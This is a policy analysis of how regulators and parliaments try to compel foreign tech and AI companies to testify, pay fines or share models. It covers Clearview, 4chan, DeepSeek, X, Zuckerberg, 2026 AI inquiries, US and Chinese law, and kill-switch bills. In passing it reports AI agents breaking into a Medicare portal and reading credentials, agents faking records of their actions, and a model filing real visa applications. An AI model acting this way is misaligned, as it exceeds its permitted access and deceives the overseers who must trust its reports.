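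The parties disagree about what counts as monitoring people in Britain, and about who does it. Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour. It also argues that if its customers do the monitoring, the law still does not apply, because they are foreign states. Privacy International, a campaign group, replies that a private company cannot claim the protection that governments enjoy (Rijo 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). So it seems to think the British order has some force, although it has an obvious reason to exaggerate the damage. Even a complete win for the regulator would only establish that the law applies, and the regulator would still have to find a way to collect the £7.5 million.

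Clearview behaved differently at home, where it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies in the United States.

#### 4chan

Ofcom began by asking 4chan for information. The site had about 1.4 million monthly visitors in Britain, 7% of its total, and Ofcom decided that this brought it under the Online Safety Act, the British law on harmful online content. 4chan did not answer, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, the first fine under the Act. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it a further £520,000, mostly for having no age checks, with daily penalties if it made no changes by 2 April.

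4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, in Washington in August 2025. 4chan told the court that it had no presence, infrastructure or operations outside the United States. The forums lost on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom was immune as an arm of a foreign state, according to Curcio (2026), *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*. The judge held that they were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", The Straits Times reported in *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*. They could still defend themselves in American courts if Ofcom ever tried to collect from them.

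Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs on 20 October 2026 that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money". Tsai, citing the political website Guido Fawkes, notes that companies had paid two of eleven fines. Four of the sites had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged. Ofcom can still ask a British court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Byrne says 4chan has already "priced in" a block.

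#### DeepSeek in Italy

The DeepSeek case is the only one of the five that involves a developer of large AI models. On 28 January 2025 the Italian data-protection authority gave the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot 20 days to say what personal data they collected, for what purposes and whether they stored it in China. They replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

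Italy's data protection authority called DeepSeek's answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The chatbot had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Those stores were the main thing Italy could reach, since DeepSeek had no office there to search. The order cut off many new users from the service but did not get the authority the answers it had asked for.

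Italy's competition authority later had more success. In June 2025 it opened a case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that its chatbot can invent facts, and it closed the case around the turn of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. Warnings are easy to add, but an honest account of where Italian data goes could be harder to provide and might need the Chinese government's permission.

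#### X in Brazil

In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered the social network X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, and on 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The closure protected X's staff but broke the Brazilian rule that such companies must have a representative in the country.

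Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil on 30 August. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company also controlled by Elon Musk. He then took about 18 million reais ($3.3 million) from the two companies' bank accounts towards X's fines. X named a new representative, blocked the user accounts as ordered and paid the remaining fines. Brazilians regained access to X on 8 October.

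The United States, the company's home state, eventually retaliated by imposing financial sanctions on Moraes in July 2025, which it lifted that December. Few regulators would want to risk that over incident logs, and a smaller country than Brazil might have given way earlier.

#### X in Australia

In April 2024, a teenage boy stabbed a bishop during a service in Sydney. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the regulator for online harm, ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X hid the posts from users in Australia, but the commissioner wanted them removed worldwide because Australians could still see them through a virtual private network, software that makes a user appear to be in another country.

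The Federal Court granted a temporary worldwide order, then refused on 13 May to extend it. Justice Geoffrey Kennett thought that worldwide removal went beyond the reasonable steps the law required, and that other countries would probably ignore or disparage such an order. The commissioner dropped the case in June. A court in the regulator's own country stopped it, so we learn little from the case about what X would have done if it had lost.

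The same regulator had more success with a narrower demand. It fined X A$610,500 in 2023 for not properly answering questions about child-abuse material. X argued that the notice had gone to Twitter Inc., which no longer existed after a merger. An appeal court rejected that argument in July 2025 and held that X had to answer.

### What predicted compliance

A company's exposure to a state seems to matter more than the breadth of the state's law. The best comparison is between companies under the Online Safety Act, because its wording is the same for all of them. 4chan, which has no staff or business in Britain, replied to Ofcom with a picture of a hamster. Meta, X and TikTok, which have both, challenged Ofcom's demands for content moderation data in a British court, whose ruling could bind them, and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

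X's conduct in Brazil supports the same conclusion. X defied the judge while removing its staff, and complied after losing money, network access and, for some weeks, one of its largest groups of users. Clearview had none of these at stake in the EU and mostly did not reply to regulators. European data-protection law covered Clearview, but that did not help regulators collect their fines.

Five cases cannot establish much, and these are not a random sample, because they became famous when somebody refused. Quiet compliance leaves little trace, but there is some evidence of how common it is. Byrne claims that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He has an interest in showing how far Ofcom reaches, and a platform that did not refuse may not have complied either. Ofcom's figures have the opposite bias. Its *4chan fined £450,000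 for not protecting children from online pornography* reported that nearly 80% of Britain's 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks. Both figures suggest that collected fines understate the law's effect. One provider introduced age checks while Ofcom was fining it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026).

Most frontier developers are more like Meta than 4chan. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, sell subscriptions through app stores and card companies, and want contracts with governments and banks. They would find a British demand hard to ignore, at least while they want those offices, sales and contracts. DeepSeek is more exposed than 4chan because it wants commercial users abroad, but its people and records are in China.

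Regulators in the five cases wanted answers, money, deleted data or blocked posts. None asked a foreign company to hand over an unreleased model or admit inspectors, the demands that matter most for AI safety. A site that adds an age check loses some visitors, whereas a developer that shows its model to a foreign state may expose its most valuable secret. X's compliance in Brazil is therefore weak evidence that a developer would hand over a model under similar pressure.

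Blocking a service does not make a company participate either. The threat of a block can work while the company still wants to come back, as X did. Once a company has accepted the loss, as 4chan says it has and as the four sites that left Britain apparently did, the state has used up its main leverage and the company has even less reason to reply. A block protects some users from a pornography site or an unsafe chatbot, but it would not have protected the hospital in D, because an agent can attack a country where its developer sells nothing. DeepSeek also lets anyone download many of its models, so Italians can run copies on their own machines or through other companies even if the app is blocked.

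## Can a parliament make a foreign AI executive testify?

Parliamentary committees usually ask for less than regulators do. They want somebody to attend, answer questions and sometimes bring documents. Many parliaments can order people on their own territory to do this and can punish refusal as contempt (obstructing the parliament's work), but an executive who stays in California can usually ignore such an order.

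### How a summons works

Australia's constitution gives each house of its parliament the powers that the British House of Commons had in 1901, including the power to compel evidence. Harry Evans, a former clerk of the Senate, wrote in the Parliament of Australia's *The Senate's Power to Obtain Evidence* that this power has no known limits in law. Committees seldom need it because nearly everyone they invite comes. If somebody refuses, the committee can vote to issue a summons, which its secretary signs and delivers by any means that ensures receipt.

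If a witness ignores the summons, the committee cannot punish them itself and reports the matter to the full Senate. The Senate can jail a person for up to six months or fine them up to A$5,000, and can fine a company up to A$25,000, according to the Parliament of Australia's manual of Senate practice. Refusing to answer without a good reason, or lying, can also be contempt. Nobody can use a witness's evidence against them in an Australian court.

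Committees can summon foreigners who are in Australia, as well as companies with foreign parents. They also take evidence from abroad by video, but Australian law can't protect those witnesses if the law of the country they are in forbids them to disclose the information. According to the manual, it would therefore be unfair to summon someone to testify from overseas or to punish them in Australia for not cooperating.

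A committee that summoned an executive in California would have nobody there to enforce the order, since legal-assistance treaties mostly serve courts and prosecutors. Some committees may not even be able to summon witnesses from elsewhere in their own country. O'Loan (2023) thinks it highly unlikely that a New South Wales committee can summon a witness who lives outside the state, because the 1901 law that gives it the power to summon witnesses does not mention people living elsewhere.

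Leaving the country can therefore be enough to avoid testifying. In 2023 Alan Joyce, who had just stepped down as head of the airline Qantas, was in Europe when he told an Australian Senate committee that personal commitments prevented him from appearing, even by video. Mondaq reports that the committee's chair reminded him of two men jailed in the 1950s, but that case involved an attempt to intimidate an MP rather than a refusal to testify. The committee published its report in October 2023 without Joyce's evidence.

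British MPs formally have similar powers but have largely stopped using the penalties. The House of Commons last fined anyone in 1666. In 2018, Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, refused an order to testify. The House admonished him in April 2019, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser within four months.

But a summons can still work on someone with a lot to lose in Britain. In July 2011, Rupert Murdoch, an American citizen whose company owned several British newspapers, declined to appear before MPs over voicemail hacking. They summoned him while he was in London, and he testified five days later.

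### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model in internal training and evaluation was researching public spending on skin-disease medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal. There it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

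The company discovered the breach in August, while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

A Senate inquiry into the effects of AI and data centres was already under way. Its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, sent written requests to OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear in Canberra on 1 October and said they "must front up", according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Neither man appeared, and both companies said the invitation had arrived only late the week before. CNA reported that Anthropic had asked for another date and that OpenAI would stay in contact about further hearings.

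Short notice is a plausible reason for the executives not to travel across the Pacific, although Senate committees considering urgent bills sometimes give witnesses only 48 hours' notice. It is a less convincing reason not to appear by video, unless the executives needed the time to prepare.

Both men could legally decline without a reason, because Hanson-Young had sent requests, not summonses, and a summons would have had no force against them in the United States. The senators could have summoned local staff instead, since Anthropic at least had executives in Australia, but those staff might have known little about a training run in California. The maximum fine of A$25,000 was also too small to deter a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day searching its records for similar incidents, which is about A$25,000 every 50 minutes.

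OpenAI instead sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to a different committee, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which met in Sydney on 6 October. Parliament had set it up in August, with a chair from the governing Labor party. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reported that Altman had declined to appear there. But *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the joint committee had never asked him to appear, so the newspaper may have confused the two inquiries.

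Because attendance was voluntary, OpenAI could choose which committee to appear before and whom to send. But Kwon gave up some legal protection by flying to Australia, where he could be summoned. Anthropic's two witnesses spoke by video link, and if they were abroad, the committee had no power to summon them.

### What Kwon told the committee

Kwon began by apologizing. He said OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company had delayed telling the government because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email. This was probably his most useful admission, because it suggests that a government can't count on noticing such intrusions by itself.

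He promised that OpenAI would notify victims at once, even with partial information, and would review its agents' tests back to November 2025. An alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said that the week before, this had let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

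The committee had to take most of this on trust. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that the company had itself searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government systems. OpenAI had published an apology the week before, so the hearing mainly added detail and a chance to ask follow-up questions.

Other committees have got less from their witnesses. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reported that an earlier Senate inquiry complained in 2024 of "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" by large technology companies. Questioning the chief executive does not solve this. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing* reported that House committees in Washington interviewed Huang for nearly 12 hours in December 2026, and that some members complained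 he kept saying he didn't remember.

The Australian committee sent Prime Minister Anthony Albanese a letter of early advice on 12 October. David Pocock, an independent senator, said an adviser in Albanese's office had marked up the letter beforehand, and he feared the inquiry was serving a political purpose. The committee's Labor chair and her opposition co-chair both insisted it was working independently, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

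On 10 November the government announced that it would require frontier developers operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation of their models and to report incidents promptly. A new regulator would enforce both duties. The government was preparing AI laws before the breach became public, so the hearings may have toughened the plan but probably did not cause it.

The committee's final report followed later that month. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says that the committee wants evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". The committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. That would trade some penalties for franker reports. Parliament has not yet legislated any of this.

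### Four companies in London

In September 2026 the Commons business committee asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to confirm by the 29th whether they would attend its October hearing, and to answer questions in writing beforehand, LBC reported. All four attended. When two other Commons committees invited Google and OpenAI to discuss copyright in early 2025, both companies declined.

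MPs had the same legal powers on both occasions, so something else must explain the difference. By autumn 2026, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, an Anthropic engineer had resigned with a public warning, and ministers were talking about legislation. A company that stayed away would have left its rivals to advise MPs on what the law should contain. OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted rules and had arguments to make for them.

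The companies still chose who would speak. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, whom MPs could not have forced to attend because, as Evans notes, the Commons cannot summon members of the House of Lords. MPs could probably have summoned Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who works in London, but the company sent Owen Larter.

### Zuckerberg's empty chair

The best-known attempt to make a foreign technology executive testify began in March 2018, after newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Damian Collins, who chaired the Commons committee on digital affairs, asked Mark Zuckerberg to appear. Facebook instead sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, who Collins complained had left about 40 questions unanswered. Collins then threatened to issue a formal summons the next time Zuckerberg entered Britain.

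Zuckerberg did testify to the US Congress that April. In May he went to Brussels to meet the leaders of the European Parliament, which had no power to compel him. They asked all their questions before he answered any, which let him choose the ones he addressed.

Collins tried again in November, this time with members of nine parliaments, including those of Canada, France, Brazil and Singapore. Zuckerberg refused to appear, even by video. Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president who was also a member of the House of Lords, answered questions next to an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name in front of it.

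But days earlier, Collins had obtained internal Facebook documents from Ted Kramer, who was visiting London. Kramer ran Six4Three, an American app company that was suing Facebook in California, and he had the documents on his laptop. A Californian court had ordered the parties to keep them secret. The Serjeant at Arms, who carries out the Commons' orders, went to Kramer's hotel and gave him two hours to produce them. When he didn't, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he risked a fine or prison. He gave in, and the committee published about 250 pages that December, including emails showing that Facebook had given some companies special access to user data. Facebook said that Six4Three had picked the documents to mislead.

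Kramer was a foreigner whom a foreign court had ordered to keep quiet, but MPs still got the documents because he was in London. With similar luck, they could get an AI developer's incident logs if a former employee or a litigant brought them to Britain. That wouldn't give MPs access to a model, and a committee can hardly plan its work around chance visits. It is also uncomfortable that MPs threatened a small businessman while Zuckerberg stayed at home at no legal risk.

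Canadian MPs went further in May 2019 and summoned Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, to the joint committee's next meeting, in Ottawa. Facebook sent two policy staff instead. The Canadian committee then voted for an open summons, which officials could deliver if either executive entered Canada. The committee's business lapsed when that parliament ended in September.

### Whether parliaments are stronger together

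The nine parliaments had no more legal power over Zuckerberg together than each had alone, because no treaty gave their joint committee a power of summons. The committee could embarrass Facebook with a photograph of his empty chair, but a company willing to accept that embarrassment can refuse nine parliaments as easily as one.

Parliaments could restrict an executive's movements if each issued an open summons like Canada's. One summons is a minor nuisance, but summonses in nine large countries would be awkward for executives like Altman and Amodei, who travel constantly to meet investors and governments. The effect would be limited because it depends on the executive wanting to visit and on each parliament being willing to punish a famous visitor. British MPs' treatment of Cummings suggests that some parliaments would be unwilling to do so.

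Cooperation also helps parliaments check testimony. OpenAI's executives testified in Sydney and London within a week of each other in October 2026, so the committees could compare their accounts. A developer would find it harder to give two parliaments different versions of an incident if both agreed on their questions beforehand.

A parliament can still pass laws that bind a company whose executives refused to testify. In February 2019 Collins's committee recommended an independent regulator for social media, and Parliament gave Ofcom that role in the Online Safety Act 2023. Under that Act, courts can in some cases convict senior managers whose companies do not answer Ofcom's demands for information.

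## What can a developer's home state demand?

American senators can serve Sam Altman with a subpoena at his office and ask a judge to enforce it, whereas Australian senators could only invite him. An American order can also cover records on servers abroad, as long as the company controls them.

### What Washington can demand

Congress has long had the power to subpoena private witnesses for sworn testimony and documents. In the 1920s the Senate sent an officer to Ohio to arrest Mally Daugherty, a banker who had ignored a subpoena in an inquiry into his brother, the former attorney general. The Supreme Court upheld the Senate's power in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), because a legislature needs information to write laws. A congressional subpoena doesn't authorize a search, and committees don't normally use one to test a product themselves.

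If a witness defies a congressional subpoena, the House or Senate can refer the case to federal prosecutors, and a conviction can bring up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying a House subpoena. But the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, and in 2022 it declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, whom the House had also held in contempt. A Democratic Congress that wanted to punish an AI executive in 2027 would need Trump's Justice Department to prosecute.

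The Senate can go to court itself instead of relying on prosecutors. In 2016 it voted 96 to 0 to sue Carl Ferrer, the head of the classified-advertising site Backpage, who had refused to hand over subpoenaed documents about how the site screened advertisements for sex trafficking. A judge ordered him to comply, and the documents helped show that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove signs of crime. The Senate published its report about 15 months after the subpoena. An AI developer might replace the model under investigation twice in that time.

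The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has two main ways to get information from companies. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order them to answer written questions under oath even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to study companion chatbots. If it suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and oral testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and disobeying the court's order is contempt.

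The FTC's authority here comes from the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. That law suits a case in which a developer told customers its agents were safely contained when they weren't. It fits less well for an unreleased model that no customer has used.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defence, comes closest to a power of inspection. It lets the president demand reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect records and premises when necessary to administer the act. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

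President Biden used section 705 in an executive order on AI in October 2023. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their test results and how they protected the models from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

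Critics had argued that a law about defence supplies did not cover commercial chatbots, but no court decided the question. The argument for using section 705 is probably stronger now that models can break into government systems. A president could revive the reports without a new AI law, but only while Congress keeps renewing section 705, which is temporary.

### How far the 2026 inquiries have gone

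Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September. He asked 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and wanted answers and documents by 1 October. OpenAI had already let in three outside researchers for six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Hawley objected that the researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that he also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details".

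Hawley's letter was a request, and there is no clear public sign that he followed it with a subpoena. OpenAI's record with such requests is mixed. It gave House Democrats only some of the incident logs they had asked for in August, and did so a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic compulsory civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi's source said that the commission also planned to make top AI executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. FTC investigations are mostly confidential, so the public may learn little unless the commission sues or settles.

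Besides California's subpoena, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa has sought information from OpenAI, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would impose roughly the oversight that OpenAI has voluntarily promised through its embedded evaluators, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw from it.

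New York's city council provided the clearest test of a subpoena against a developer. It invited five companies to testify under oath on 5 October. Meta agreed. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, ignored a subpoena and sent nobody.

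The council then said it would ask a state judge to enforce the subpoena, and SpaceX agreed to testify two days later. TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* reports that the company offered an employee who works on AI policy, by video. Menin called the testimony "simply unacceptable" in BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. So the prospect of a court order got a reluctant company to attend within days, which no foreign parliament managed with Zuckerberg, but the council didn't get a senior witness or answers that satisfied it.

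### Whether there is a federal duty to report

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 visa applications with the State Department. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one and submitted that. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had just created, responded by declaring that all AI companies must report and remedy such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

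A week later three federal agencies published guidance on handling these incidents. The guidance, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), lists ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is "Notify Government". The task force was still working on national reporting standards when it met on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials at the meeting urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report more, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg story. In CNA's slightly different account, the task force discussed legal protection for operators of critical infrastructure.

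This falls short of compulsion, although a company that hid an incident might worry about the FTC, whose chairman helps lead the task force. Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November.

Congress had not passed a reporting or testing mandate by the start of December either. The most forceful bipartisan bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown, and developers that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, wants it passed before this Congress ends, but it is still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries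 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and it began inside a test.

The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, covers transparency, audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties on these subjects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is reworking it to leave stricter state laws in place and may go ahead without her Republican partner.

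The November elections improved the odds of an investigation more than the odds of a law. From January the Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they need to get past a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas without his signature. Leading House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, though the companies can refuse for now.

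### What the states require

In 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law specifically for frontier developers. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get some means of checking it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The Californian and New York laws differ mainly in deadlines and penalties.

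| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
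| Other reports | Public safety framework; report on each new model; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Much the same, plus registration with the state |
| Audits | No compulsory audit; large developers must describe their use of outside evaluators | No compulsory audit; the safety framework must cover third-party evaluation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for some filing failures |

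Neither law makes a developer attend a forum or show anyone a model, and the penalties are small for companies of this size. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

The definition of a reportable incident may matter more than the deadline. California's definition covers some events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, but MeriTalk reported that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked records of the agents' actions. OpenAI could claim the exclusion because the test was meant to provoke hacking, though California could reply that it wasn't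 designed to provoke deception. Under a clearer definition, the company wouldn't have to decide for itself within 15 days whether the incident was reportable.

New York's law can cover a company headquartered in San Francisco, London or Hangzhou if its model operates in the state, according to the National Law Review's guide to the act. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court weakened an argument companies sometimes make, that one state may not regulate business in another. It let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were elsewhere. New York would find it as hard as any foreign regulator to collect a penalty from a Chinese developer, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in the state.

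### What the Constitution protects

#### Speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. Businesses get less protection when the government requires them to disclose facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Court let Ohio require lawyers to mention certain costs in their advertisements, because the information was factual and uncontroversial.

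The most awkward precedent for AI reporting requirements is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social networks to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that this was probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions on contested subjects. A developer might make the same objection to having to publish its assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe. California can reply that the developer writes its own framework, and that the number of agents that escaped from a test is a fact rather than an opinion.

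A duty to give evidence is easier to defend legally. Courts have made witnesses answer relevant questions for centuries, and in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the Supreme Court refused to excuse even journalists who had promised their sources secrecy. A witness reports what they know and remains free to disagree with whoever is asking. If Congress ordered a developer to sign a summit declaration that AI threatens humanity, it would be forcing the company to profess the government's opinion, and a court would probably treat that like the compulsory flag salute. A forum with compulsory powers is therefore legally safer asking staff when they noticed an escape and what they did next than asking them to agree that it was a warning to humanity.

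Even a duty to testify has limits. *Watkins v. United States* (1957) requires a committee's questions to be relevant to its authorised subject. Executives can also refuse to answer if the truth might incriminate them, which could matter a lot after a hacking incident. A corporation has no such right and still has to hand over its documents.

#### Searches

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a workplace-safety inspector, and the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant. Industries with a long history of close regulation are an exception, but AI has no comparable history, and in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and car scrapyards.

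The warrant requirement is a limited obstacle, because *Barlow's* lets an inspector get a warrant without suspecting a crime, by showing that a neutral plan selected the business. A judge can issue the warrant without notifying the company first, which leaves it no time to alter its logs. A law authorising data centre inspections could include this procedure. Demands for documents are easier still. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld FTC orders for company reports, holding that such demands are lawful if they are within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant.

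#### Trade secrets

A trade secret is property, so the government may owe compensation if it destroys the secret by publishing it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned safety data that a pesticide maker had given federal regulators. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could amount to a taking if the government had promised confidentiality, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that officials might release it. A federal appeals court later struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients.

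Regulators can avoid much of this trouble by keeping what they learn confidential. California and New York both let developers redact secrets from published documents. Evaluators can also test a model on the developer's own machines, which avoids creating another copy that could be stolen. But courts will rarely stop a congressional committee from publishing what it has obtained, so a developer may have good reason to fear a careless committee.

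### What China requires

In China, a developer's duties depend mainly on whether it offers a service to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for people in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This requirement covers most popular chatbots. The filing includes the type of algorithm and the company's own risk assessment.

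Article 19 goes further than anything in the Californian or New York laws. When the authorities inspect a service, the provider must explain the source, size, type and labelling of its training data and how the algorithm works, and must give technical help. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and companies have no American-style constitutional right to demand a warrant.

But these powers serve political control as well as safety. The official security standard mostly concerns what a chatbot says. It lists 31 kinds of risk in a model's training data and answers, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions for providers to keep. Article 2 of these measures exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public, so a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI's unreleased model would probably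 not need a filing under them, even if its agents were attacking other companies.

The filing rules don't forbid companies from taking part in foreign fora, and Zhipu AI, a Beijing-based developer, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. But the rules do little to help those fora, because the assessments go to Chinese officials and nothing in the rules provides for sharing them. A company can attend fairly easily if the Chinese government doesn't object, but it could need government approval under the Data Security Law to give test data to a foreign regulator. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek's founder had turned down an invitation to the Paris summit.

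### When the home state prefers to shield

The American government can also protect its developers from demands made by others, including US states. In February 2026, Utah legislators were considering a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

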